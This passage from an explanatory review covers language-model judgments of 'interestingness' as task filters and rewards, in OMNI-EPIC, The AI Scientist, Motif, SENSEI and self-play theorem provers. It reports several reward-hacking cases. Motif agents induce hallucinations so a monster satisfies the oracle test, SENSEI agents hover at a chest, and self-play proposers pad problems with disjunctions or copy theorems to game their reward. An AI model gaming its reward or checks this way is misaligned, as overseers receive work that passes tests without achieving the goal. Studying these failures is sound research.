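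The circularity does not explain the whole advantage, because the full system also beat both reduced versions on plain ANNECS. But neither count reliably excludes trivial variations. In two consecutive tasks in the main run, the robot had to push a two-metre, five-kilogram cube into a circular zone on a 50-by-50-metre surface. The tasks differ mainly in whether the robot starts from a fixed or a random position. The second may be a reworking of the first after a failure, but if the robot learned both, both counted toward ANNECS-OMNI.

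Faldor and colleagues also note that the score kept rising for as long as they had the resources to run the system. The score is a cumulative count, which cannot fall, so the rise shows only that the system was still producing tasks that pass.

The other comparison measured diversity without asking a model what is interesting. The team computed an embedding of each task's description and code, projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, divided that space into a grid and counted the squares that contained at least one task. In the long runs without training, the full system filled significantly more squares than either reduced version. But each method had only three runs. If the full system and a reduced version were equally good, all three runs of the full system would still beat all three runs of the reduced version one time in 20. In the shorter runs with training, the differences were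 not always significant, which the team attributes to the length of the runs.

This measure is meaningful only if tasks with different text and code also differ in a way that matters. Moving a ball-kicking task from a field to a restaurant could put it in a new square without requiring a new skill. Novelty search had the same problem in the open maze. The measure is also not fully independent of the system, because the embedding model it uses also selects the examples for the generator.

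The two comparisons suggest that asking for interesting tasks produces a wider range of tasks and more tasks that the robots can learn. They do not show that the robots became more capable in general, which would require testing them on tasks the system had not invented.

### Tasks for language models

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, with language models as the learners. Their system, AC/DC, breeds a population of small models by merging the weights of existing ones and adding random changes. Meanwhile, a larger model writes tasks for them, each consisting of a question, an answer and a scoring program. It creates new tasks by making earlier ones harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the small models can solve them.

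For each new task, AC/DC uses embedding similarity to find the three closest tasks in the archive, and a judge model then decides whether the new task is different enough to keep. This judgment covers only novelty, while the one in OMNI-EPIC also covers whether a task is useful or fun. The larger model also tries to solve its own tasks, which exposes mistakes, and the system drops tasks that none of the small models can solve.

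The team tested the small models on standard benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming that had not been used in breeding them. They measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. For groups of eight, inventing new tasks during breeding gave 3.62% better coverage than using a fixed set of synthetic tasks. This is evidence that generated tasks can build abilities that are useful outside the system. Coverage is a generous measure, though, because a user has to know which of the eight answers to trust. When the system had to give a single answer, its average advantage over eight attempts by the original model fell from about 2% to about 1%.

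The novelty filter contributed little to these results. Removing it lowered coverage by at most about 1.2%, while removing a filter for models that produce gibberish lowered it by up to 2.5%. One likely reason is that the larger model already has access to earlier tasks when it writes new ones, so it produces few duplicates for the filter to remove.

Three expert reviewers rated 47 of AC/DC's tasks and judged 97.8% correct, 68.9% unlike standard benchmarks and 37.8% creative. Only 6.1% of the ordinary benchmark questions they rated counted as creative. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that one unchanging model writes all the tasks, which limits how varied they can be.

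### Research ideas as tasks

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar design to machine learning research. The system gave a language model a small working program and an archive of earlier ideas, and prompted it to propose an interesting new research direction. The model wrote a plan and rated its idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The system then searched an academic database and discarded ideas too close to published work. It wrote code for the remaining ideas, ran the experiments, wrote a paper and reviewed it, for about $15 a paper.

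Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's ratings were too generous. Their showcase idea was to split a small data-generating network into two branches, one for overall structure and one for detail. The model rated it 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty, but the system's reviewer gave the finished paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it. The team thought the method did improve results, though perhaps not for the reasons given in that paper. The novelty search was also lenient, passing 49 of 51 ideas from Claude Sonnet 3.5.

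The AI Scientist is designed, like OMNI-EPIC, to add completed work to an archive that shapes the next proposal. In the experiments, however, the team generated ideas without waiting for reviews of the earlier papers, which was faster and did not lower the average review score. New ideas could therefore build on earlier ideas but not on experimental results. *Nature* published a later version in March 2026. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, who worked on OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and The AI Scientist, still described discoveries that build on one another as a goal for further research.

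An independent test of the original system found that its interestingness ratings had no apparent effect on what it did. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran it on the problem of reducing recommendation software's energy use. The system sorted ideas by its yes-or-no novelty label and did not use the numerical ratings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model's interestingness ratings could identify good research. The request for interesting ideas may still have influenced what the model proposed.

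The novelty label was unreliable. All 12 ideas received it, including well-known techniques and one of the evaluators' own seed ideas, which already appeared under the same name in the database the system searched. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One of the resulting papers claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up. Beel and colleagues tested a single dataset and research topic with a 2024 model, GPT-4o, so the failure rates they found are a poor guide to later systems.

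The version of the system described in *Nature* did better. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received an average review score of 6.33 and would probably have been accepted, but the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the result does not show how well the system can choose among its own ideas.

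Yamada and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the common failures, but they also report that newer models produce better papers, based on scores from an automated reviewer. That reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. A different automated reviewer, in *ScientistOne* (2026), accepted none of 15 papers from a later version of The AI Scientist. It scored them lower for soundness than for originality, so dull ideas were not their only weakness. However, this comparison comes from the developers of a rival system.

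The successful paper, submitted to a workshop on negative results, reported that a technique for training neural networks had not worked. The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026), a commentary on the *Nature* publication, called that finding underwhelming and considered how the system had produced it more interesting.

By late 2026, technical skill was less of an obstacle. Julian Togelius, who studies games and open-endedness, describes AI agents in *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius, 2026) as in some senses superhuman at coding and mathematics. But he writes that an agent asked to devise its own research idea typically returns a "fairly solid but also quite boring paper" about incremental progress on a minor problem. This is one researcher's experience in his own field. He adds that such a paper would once have been a respectable first publication for a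 PhD student, and he expects PhD programmes to put more weight on students' taste in questions now that agents can do much of the technical work.

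## Can a model's sense of interest serve as a reward?

In OMNI, a language model helps choose the tasks, but the agent earns its reward by completing them, so each task needs a description in words and a check for success. Several groups have tried to avoid these requirements by using the model's judgment as the intrinsic reward, so that the agent earns reward whenever it reaches a situation the model rates highly. The judgment then has to be more reliable than when it is only used to filter out most of the dull tasks, because an agent trained to collect as much reward as possible can exploit its errors.

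### Rewards for suggested goals

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, took an early step in this direction with a method called ELLM (Exploring with LLMs). At every step, a program describes in words what the agent sees and carries, and a language model suggests what to do next, such as chopping a tree. After the agent acts, another program describes what it did. If $c$ is that description and $g_1, \dots, g_k$ are the suggestions, the reward is

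$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i \text{sim}(c, g_i) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where sim measures how similar the embeddings of the two texts are, up to a maximum of 1.

The team tested ELLM in a version of Crafter with 260 possible actions, many of them senseless, such as drinking a furnace. ELLM's agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, while agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three. Agents whose goals came from an oracle that suggested only sensible ones unlocked nine. One of the novelty methods differed from the oracle only in that it also rewarded senseless actions, so the gap between their scores measures how much common sense helps in this game. ELLM closed roughly half of that gap.

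About a third of ELLM's rewards still went to actions that made no sense, a category that includes attacking a plant. The model also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agents had no incentive to learn how. The prompt's two worked examples already named six of the ten sensible actions that earned agents rewards, although a preliminary test with fewer examples worked about as well.

Asking a language model at every step is also slow. Du and colleagues estimate that the queries for a run of five million steps would take 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars if the answers were not stored and reused.

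### From comparisons to a score

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) finished querying the language model, Llama 2, before they trained the agent. They worked with NetHack, a game in which the player descends through a randomly generated dungeon. Between 10% and 20% of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." The team collected messages from earlier agents' play and formed 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they asked Llama 2 which message was the better sign of progress in the game, and let it choose neither.

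They then trained a small network to give each message $a$ a score $r(a)$ that reproduces these choices. The scores imply a probability that the language model prefers $a$ to $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{y=a}\log P(a \succ b) + \mathbb{1}_{y=b}\log P(b \succ a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}_{y=\varnothing}\big(\log P(a \succ b) + \log P(b \succ a)\big)\Big]$$

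where $y$ is the language model's answer, $\varnothing$ means that it chose neither, and each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose two messages have scores of 2 and 0. The network then expects the language model to pick the first 88% of the time. If it did pick the first, the loss is 0.13, and if it picked the second, the loss is 2.13, which pushes the scores towards the opposite order. An answer of "neither" pulls the two scores together. After training, the network can score any message without consulting the language model.

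Agents trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the game's score itself. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that come early. A usual novelty bonus arrives when the agent sees something new, but Llama 2 favoured messages such as the one about the door, which tend to come just before a discovery. A version that gave every message the same value was not competitive, so the preferences themselves mattered. The standard prompt mentioned useful aims such as killing monsters and collecting gold. A prompt without these hints still worked well, though less so.

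In another task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward added to the reward for success, agents completed the task about 30% of the time, where earlier methods without human demonstrations made no meaningful progress. But they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould, which made them hallucinate, and then wait beside a monster until it looked like the oracle. This satisfied the game's test for success. Agents trained only on the reward for success did not find this trick. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced agents that went down to look for the real oracle. When the team changed the test so that hallucinations did not count, agents with the original prompt still succeeded, but less often.

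### A score that never falls

ELLM and Motif each need an extra rule to work, because the model's judgment of a situation stays the same however often the agent returns to it. A novelty reward normally fades as the agent becomes familiar with what it has found, unless what it has found is noise. A fixed interest score never fades, so the agent does best by finding the highest score it can easily repeat and staying there. This is another degenerate attractor, and it can occur even when the environment has no randomness and the model's scores are accurate.

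ELLM's rule is to reward each suggested goal at most once per episode. When Du and colleagues removed it, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals. Motif divides the score by a count:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)\,/\,N(m)^{3} & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of times the message $m$ has appeared in the episode, and $\epsilon$ is set so that the lower half of the scores count as zero. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the reward for the first, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Repeating a message forever would earn a total of only about 1.2 times the first reward. Without the count, agents fell into endless loops. Llama 2's scores encouraged them to seek out armour and weapons, which is a sound strategy in NetHack, but this version of the game gave them no action for using them.

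The count is meant to prevent repetition, but it treats messages as different if their wording differs at all. One of the messages that Motif's reward favoured most reports picking up three gold pieces. Picking up four produces another message with a separate count, so trivial variation can again earn reward.

### Asking which picture is more interesting

Motif's count, like a count of visits, is of little use to a robot with a camera. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) extended Motif to agents that receive images and replaced the count with a measure of uncertainty. In a summary for general readers, Sancaktar and colleagues compare the foundation model to an "artificial caregiver" that tells a playing child which scenes seem interesting.

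The method begins with pictures from an agent trained by Plan2Explore, an established curiosity method that rewards an agent for reaching situations where several predictors disagree. The team showed GPT-4 two of these pictures at a time and asked which was more interesting. GPT-4 could also answer that both were, or that it could not tell. They then trained a network on the answers with Motif's loss, using pictures in place of messages. The network gives each picture a score, $r^{\text{sem}}$.

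One set of experiments used Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. GPT-4 judged 200,000 pairs of scenes twice, once from each of two camera angles, and the team kept the 70% of pairs on which its two answers agreed. This cost about $1,200 at the prices the team reports.

People helped GPT-4 considerably. The Robodesk prompt listed holding an object, opening the drawer and making a stack as interesting, and stretching the arm without touching anything as uninteresting. The team also tested SENSEI General, in which GPT-4 first looked at the desk and described for itself what would be worth exploring. With this version, the robot handled objects about as often as with the original prompt, so the written hints were not essential. However, the team had used a hand-written rule about what is interesting to select pairs with a clear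 contrast, and SENSEI General used the same data.

The other experiments used MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from NetHack. GPT-4 sometimes refused to judge pictures of the standard character, perhaps because its horned helmet looked demonic, so the team used a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt instead.

### Predicting interest and uncertainty

While it explores, the agent learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. SENSEI uses an existing design called DreamerV3, which summarises the past in a memory $h_t$ and the present in a short code $z_t$. Each step has three parts:

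$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \sim p(\hat z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1})$$

The model encodes the current observation $o_t$, updates its memory with the action $a_t$, and predicts the next code before the next image arrives. Sancaktar and colleagues added an output that predicts the interest score from $h_t$ and $z_t$. While planning, the agent has no picture to score, but it can use this output to estimate how interesting a situation would be.

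The uncertainty term comes from Plan2Explore. Eight networks predict the next code, and the agent earns reward where their predictions differ:

$$r^{\text{dis}}_t = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \text{Var}_n\big(\hat z^{\,n}_{j,t}\big)$$

The code consists of $J$ numbers, and $\hat z^{\,n}_{j,t}$ is network $n$'s prediction of the $j$-th. The networks have had little data from unfamiliar situations, so their predictions there disagree and the variance is high, but it falls as they learn.

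SENSEI then combines the two rewards with weights that depend on where the agent is:

$$r^{\text{expl}}_t = \begin{cases} \alpha^{\text{explore}}\, \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t + \beta^{\text{explore}}\, r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{if } \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t \ge Q_k \\ \alpha^{\text{go}}\, \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t + \beta^{\text{go}}\, r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $Q_k$ is a high percentile of the predicted interest scores in the agent's recent training data. The agent mainly heads for something interesting while the predicted score is below $Q_k$, and tries out new actions where the score is above it, because uncertainty counts for more there.

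In a MiniHack task called KeyChest, the agent has to find a key in a maze of rooms and use it to open a chest. The team set the threshold at the 90th percentile. Above it, interest has a weight of 0.25 and uncertainty a weight of 1; below it, the weights are 1 and 0.05. For example, standing at the chest with the key might have an interest score of 0.9 when the threshold is 0.8. If the agent waits there, in a situation it knows well, its uncertainty might be 0.05 and its reward 0.28. If it tries an action whose result it cannot yet predict, with an uncertainty of 0.6, the reward is 0.83. A reward based on interest alone would be 0.9 in both cases.

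Under this rule, a familiar scene with an interest score of 0.79, just below the threshold, would earn 0.79, far more than waiting at the chest. But an agent could not keep earning that much by staying there. As such scenes become common in its data, the threshold drops to their level, and they start to earn the lower reward as well.

### Keys, chests and drawers

The agents explored MiniHack for 500,000 steps without any reward for completing a task. Over ten runs, SENSEI's agents picked up keys, opened locked doors and completed both test tasks more often than Plan2Explore's. In the second task, KeyRoom, the agent has to find a key in a large room and unlock a smaller room that contains the exit.

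Without the uncertainty term, the agent kept collecting the fixed score instead of exploring further. In KeyRoom it often picked up the key but then explored too little to find the door. In KeyChest it often carried the key to the chest without opening it. Sancaktar and colleagues write that it "simply hovers around the chest". Opening the chest ends the episode, so an agent that got there at step 200 of 800 would give up 600 steps of high scores by opening it. GPT-4 was right that an agent at a chest with a key is in an interesting position, but the position is interesting because of what the agent could do next, and the agent could keep receiving the reward without doing it.

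In Robodesk, each method had a million steps of exploration and three runs. SENSEI's robot interacted with most objects more often than robots trained by Plan2Explore or by random network distillation. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, which sometimes pushed a block off the table by accident. Random network distillation moved the arm around the middle of the desk, where it hit the buttons. Without the reward for uncertainty, SENSEI's robot kept mainly to the buttons, the drawer and one block, all near its starting position, and neglected the ball, the cabinet and the other block.

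The team tried adding the two rewards together with six pairs of fixed weights, but none performed consistently as well as the switching rule. When interest had a large weight, the robot again kept to the drawer, the buttons and the nearby block. All four settings they tried for the switching rule did at least as well as Plan2Explore.

The robot interacted with objects more often when GPT-4 was replaced with a hand-written rule that read the objects' positions and movements from the simulator. GPT-4 was therefore a noisy judge of a fairly simple question. Starting from data with more varied interactions helped further and changed which objects the robot preferred. SENSEI can learn to rank only the kinds of scene that an earlier agent has already produced, so it partly reinforces the tendencies of the method that collected its pictures.

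### Learning a task afterwards

Exploration should also make later tasks easier to learn. To test this, Sancaktar and colleagues kept the world models from the MiniHack runs and trained new policies on each task's actual rewards. Agents with SENSEI's world model learned both tasks faster than agents with Plan2Explore's, and faster than DreamerV3 trained from scratch. In KeyRoom, PPO, a standard method without a world model, needed more than 20 million steps to solve the task consistently, roughly ten to a hundred times as many as SENSEI's agents. Agents with Plan2Explore's world model, which came from exploring by uncertainty alone, did not consistently do better than agents trained from scratch.

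The likely reason is that SENSEI's agents had opened more doors and chests, which gave their world models more data on the events that matter. The comparison favours SENSEI somewhat, because it also trained its interest score on pictures from an earlier 500,000-step run of Plan2Explore and, including that run, used twice as much experience.

The method can also help an agent that already has a task. In a thread announcing the paper, Sancaktar (2025) reports an experiment in which agents received rewards for progress in the video game Pokémon Red. SENSEI won the first gym badge, an early milestone, within two million steps, but Plan2Explore and DreamerV3 did not.

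### Which part deals with noise?

A preference for interesting scenes protects against noise only if the judge rates the noise as uninteresting. The table lists what each system relies on, going by its design.

| | Against trivial goals | Against repetition | Against noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | The model suggests sensible goals | Each goal pays once per episode | Random events pay only if they match a suggestion |
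| Motif | Preference scores, with the lower half set to zero | Repeated messages pay much less | Low preference scores, if the messages are dull |
| SENSEI | Preference scores for images | Disagreement falls with familiarity | Disagreement falls once the predictors agree |

Motif's count could even make noise more attractive, because a source of random but exciting messages would keep producing new wordings, each with a count of one. SENSEI should be less vulnerable. After a television has changed channels at random enough times, SENSEI's eight predictors should settle on the same average forecast. They would still be wrong about the next channel, but the uncertainty reward would disappear because they agreed. If GPT-4 rated the television as interesting, though, the interest term would still add reward at its reduced weight. The team's experiments included no such source of noise, so this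 argument remains untested.

SENSEI's defence against triviality has a gap that OMNI's does not, because in SENSEI GPT-4 compares two pictures without any record of the agent's past, whereas OMNI's labels depend on what the agent can already do. A robot arranging cutlery would probably look more interesting than one with its arm folded, and it would look just as interesting after a thousand arrangements. Only the uncertainty term could push the robot to try something else, and each new arrangement that the predictors have not yet learned would raise that term again. SENSEI can therefore steer a robot away from waving its arm and towards the objects on a desk, but it cannot detect when the robot has handled those objects in enough ways.

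Some later systems use vision-language models for exploration without learning a fixed score for scenes. *Imagine, verify, execute* gives the model a memory, has it propose what a robot should try next, and checks whether the proposal is physically possible. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) rewards a vision-language model agent for prediction error instead of having a model judge what is interesting. The agent writes down what it expects to see before it acts.

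## Does a model's judgment keep self-play from degenerating?

SENSEI's judge scored each scene without any record of what the robot had already mastered. Self-play, which trains language models on problems they write themselves, makes the reward depend on what they can already solve. One model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to solve them. The proposer earns reward for problems that the solver finds neither easy nor impossible, so it has to move on once the solver has mastered a type of problem. The pair could in principle keep improving indefinitely without new problems from people, but proposers tend to drift towards suitably hard problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

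### Why suitable difficulty is not enough

The solver attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the answers. For coding problems, the program runs the code. For mathematics it is often Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, two common rewards for the proposer are

$$R = 1 - s \ \text{ for } 0 < s < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

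The formula on the left favours the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve. The one on the right is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

Both are closely related to learnability, the score $p(1-p)$ that did so well in Crafter. But in Crafter the score only chose among tasks on a fixed list. In self-play, training changes the proposer so that its problems score higher, and it can make a problem harder in ways that have nothing to do with what the solver needs to learn. Adding ten irrelevant conditions to an easy equation might cut the solver's success from eight attempts in eight to three. The problem then gets the same reward as one that introduces an important technique and has the same success rate.

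*Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that a proposer rewarded only for medium difficulty often writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and adds a filter to reject them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a filter in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained a model to predict the output of Python programs it had written itself. Their filter ran each program twice and kept it only if it finished and gave the same output both times. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to around 70%, even when the model was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

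Without the filter, the solver collapsed partly because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on Python's internal randomness or on side effects, which no solver can learn to predict. This is a new version of the noisy television problem. In a simpler language where every program has one definite answer, a solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its starting level even without the filter.

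Filters of this kind do not catch problems that are valid but pointless. Lean can check a proof of a convoluted theorem as well as any other. Pu and colleagues found that learning levelled off even with their filter, because the proposer could generate only a limited number of new problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), which trained a model to write formally verified Rust programs, found that reliable checking was important, but so were the difficulty and variety of the proposed problems.

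### A third role

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, added a judge to keep the proposer's problems useful over long runs. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with three copies of the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which serve as a solver, a proposer (called the Conjecturer in the paper) and a Guide that scores the proposer's problems. Only the solver and proposer learn during self-play.

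The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every theorem. For each one it has never proved, the proposer writes a lemma, a smaller theorem that should be easier to prove and should help with the target. The solver makes eight attempts at each lemma as well. It then learns from its correct proofs, but only on problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer learns from the product of two scores:

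$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The solve-rate score is $1 - s$, except that it is zero for lemmas the solver never proved and for the easiest 30% of the round. For the other score, the Guide rates three things: how relevant the lemma is to its target ($v$, from 0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is ($c$, from 0 to 4), and whether it contains premises that the proof does not need ($d$, which is 1 if so and 0 if not). Then

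$$R_{\text{guide}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \ge 3 \\ \max\big(0,\; v + (2 - c) + (1 - d)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver proves a clear, relevant lemma in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance and finds no fault with its form. Multiplying its difficulty score of 0.75 by its Guide score of 7 gives a reward of 5.25. Another lemma has a tangled conclusion, and the solver proves it once in eight attempts. On difficulty alone it would get a higher reward, 0.875 against 0.75, but its complexity reduces its Guide score to zero, so its reward is also zero.

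The rubric weights form heavily. A tidy lemma unrelated to its target can score 4 out of 8, while a very useful one with a tangled conclusion scores 0. The Guide also receives only the lemma and its target, not earlier lemmas, so only the solve rate can prevent repetition.

### A clean problem and a degenerate one

Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and kept everything else the same. After the models had written about four million texts, the proposer began producing many more problems that the solver could learn from. These problems had long conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or" (disjunctions). The share of problems with such conclusions rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the original theorems.

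The team shows two problems from late in training, both written for the same unsolved theorem about side lengths. The version with the Guide produced a lemma that assumes a particular ordering of the sides by length. A proof by cases requires such an assumption, so the lemma is a natural step towards proving the theorem. The version without the Guide produced a convoluted statement full of disjunctions.

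Disjunctions can make a problem harder without making it more instructive. In an invented example, a clean problem would be to prove that $x + 1/x \ge 2$ for a positive number $x$. A degenerate version would be to prove that $x + 1/x \ge 2$, or $x^2 = 3x - 7$, or $x$ is below one ninth while $x^3$ exceeds 5. Proving any one of the alternatives is enough, but only the first is ever true. Having to identify it lowers the solver's success rate, although the mathematics is the same.

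However, the rubric explicitly penalizes disjunctions, so their rarity under the Guide shows mainly that the proposer learned to follow the rubric. A program could also count disjunctions and measure length without a language model, much as embeddings could remove numerical repeats in Crafter. Bailey and colleagues did not compare the Guide with a score computed this way. In another field, *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) rewards problems using a designed score for their structure, which worked better than rewarding them by solve rate. It matters more whether the Guide helped the solver prove more of the original theorems.

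### How much the Guide helped

To compare long runs, the team fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved at least once and used it to estimate where that share would level off:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the number of generations so far, $R_0$ is the share proved at the start, and $A$ is the estimated ceiling. The curve is halfway from $R_0$ to $A$ when $C$ equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how quickly it rises. The full method's ceiling was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. The solver trained without a proposer failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in four million generations. The full method proved almost 10% of these, but it took eight million generations.

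The other versions show where this gain came from.

| Version | Lemmas written for unsolved theorems | Guide | Proposer learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than with no Guide, better than the solver alone |
| No targets | No | No | Yes | No better than the solver alone |

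The Guide raised the estimated ceiling by 1.6 percentage points, not much more than the uncertainty of the curve fit, which the team puts at about 1.1 points. The version with the Guide led throughout training, so the benefit is probably real, but it is small. Most of the improvement over the solver alone came from showing the proposer an unsolved theorem. Without that, the proposer still wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but they did not help the solver prove any more of the targets.

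Only the version with no targets instructed its proposer to be interesting. Its prompt asked for a theorem that was "interesting and mathematically meaningful", but its problems were the least useful, so a general request for interesting mathematics did not make up for the lack of a specific goal. This doesn't show that a sense of what is interesting is worthless, because no judge enforced the instruction, the reward depended only on the solve rate, and the experiment counted only progress on the chosen theorems.

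Leaving the proposer untrained prevented it from drifting, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of lemma the proposer wrote and ran short of new ones. With a different training rule, the solver's answers became almost identical across attempts, so it solved nearly every problem either always or never. The proposer then earned hardly any reward, and the full method reached the same maximum performance as the solver alone.

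Bailey and colleagues also compared their 7-billion-parameter solver with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model nearly a hundred times larger. After about 200 rounds of self-play, the small model had proved more of the theorems than the large one did with four attempts at each. But the small model had trained on these theorems and made more than a thousand attempts at each. The comparison shows what long training on a fixed set of problems can achieve, but not that the small model is a better prover in general. A fairer comparison is with *STP* (2025), an earlier self-play system by Dong and Ma, which trains its proposer on conjectures that the solver can barely prove. Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about a million generations.

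### Where the Guide's standards came from

The Guide's rubric came partly from human judgment. Bailey and colleagues write that they did a long test run, identified flaws in the problems it generated, and changed the Guide's prompt to penalize those flaws. They add that the details of the prompt greatly affect what the proposer writes. The Guide then applied these standards to far more problems than anyone could have read. It also learned to format its answers from 2,048 examples by another model, GPT-4.1 mini, and may have picked up some of that model's judgments too.

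The targets also came from people. Most began as human-written math problems, ranging from school exercises to undergraduate work, which software had translated into Lean. The Guide rated each lemma's relevance to one of these targets. The method therefore shows that a language model can help keep training directed at a goal people have chosen, but it does not test whether the model could choose worthwhile goals itself.

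Within those limits, the Guide continued to work well. The average score it gave started high and stayed high through training, although the proposer was learning to raise it. A proposer that had learned to exploit the Guide's flaws would also score high, a risk that *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) notes for any learned stand-in for quality. But the problems also remained short and free of clutter, and the solver went on proving new theorems. As the solver got closer to proving a theorem, it also trained on that theorem's lemmas more often. This would be expected if the lemmas were helping, though it could also happen because the solver was getting better at that kind of mathematics generally.

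The team expects that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because which lemmas are useful will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour lemmas whose targets the solver proves soon afterwards.

### Rewarding problems for their training value

*CompassPlay* (2026) directly estimates how much the solver would gain from a problem, instead of using a judge. An earlier method called SOAR measures this gain for groups of problems by training a copy of the solver on them and testing it, which is slow. In the CompassPlay team's version of SOAR, each step required 16 extra training runs, and 20 steps took more computing time than 200 steps of CompassPlay.

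CompassPlay uses gradients instead. When a model learns from a solved problem, the gradient of its error, or loss, determines how to change its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Let $g$ be the gradient for a new problem and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for some reference problems that represent what the solver should get better at. If $\theta$ stands for the solver's parameters, $L_{\text{ref}}$ for its loss on the reference problems and $\eta$ for the size of a small training step, then training on the new problem reduces that loss by about

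$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\, \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. A problem could raise it simply by having a long gradient, so the reward keeps only the direction:

$$r = \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

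It is 1 if both would change the solver in the same way, 0 if the changes are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Two problems with the same solve rate can therefore receive very different rewards.

The team first tried this on a model that writes and solves coding problems. The reference was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. CompassPlay averaged 58.4% accuracy on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for a reward based on difficulty. The coding result is more reliable, because the mathematics scores varied widely across the three runs. CompassPlay also takes longer per step. With equal computing time, it led by about one point or less, and it was behind earlier in training.

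The second test used the same 3,323 Lean theorems, but the proposer now saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match that proof's gradient is to write the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the problems that qualified for the reward were close copies of the theorem the proposer had seen. An audit at an earlier round found that more than three quarters were the same theorem with only the names changed. Copies were rare under the difficulty reward. Bailey and colleagues' proposer had little to gain from copying because it saw only unsolved theorems, and a copy that the solver cannot prove earns nothing.

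The CompassPlay team fixed this by multiplying the reward by $1 - J$, where $J$ is the overlap in wording between the new problem and the theorem it came from, so a perfect copy earns nothing. Copies then fell below 0.5%, and the solver proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward, using 40% less computing time. By round 150, its lead was only 2,031 theorems to 2,010. Progress is slow by that stage, so a small lead in theorems corresponds to a large saving in time. Both comparisons rest on a single run of each method. Rewarding the proposer only for different wording worked slightly worse than rewarding it for difficulty.

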